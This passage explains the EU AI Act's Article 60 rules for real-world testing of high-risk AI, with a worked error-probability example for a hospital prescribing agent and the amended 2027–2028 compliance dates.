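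Under Article 60, the developer must submit a test plan to the national authority and get its approval. In countries that allow it, 30 days without a reply counts as approval. Participants must generally give informed consent, qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months and may be extended by another six.

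The Act does not set a minimum number of cases. It requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, but lets the developers choose both. In a six-month test, a hospital with 20 discharges a day would produce about 3,600 drafts. If one in 2,500 got through with a dangerous error, the chance of at least one such error during the test would be 76%, though somebody would still have to notice it.

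An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including this testing requirement. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the prescribing agent. Article 60 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties and seems to have kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. It was written for the listed uses, and medical devices have separate EU rules for studies with patients.
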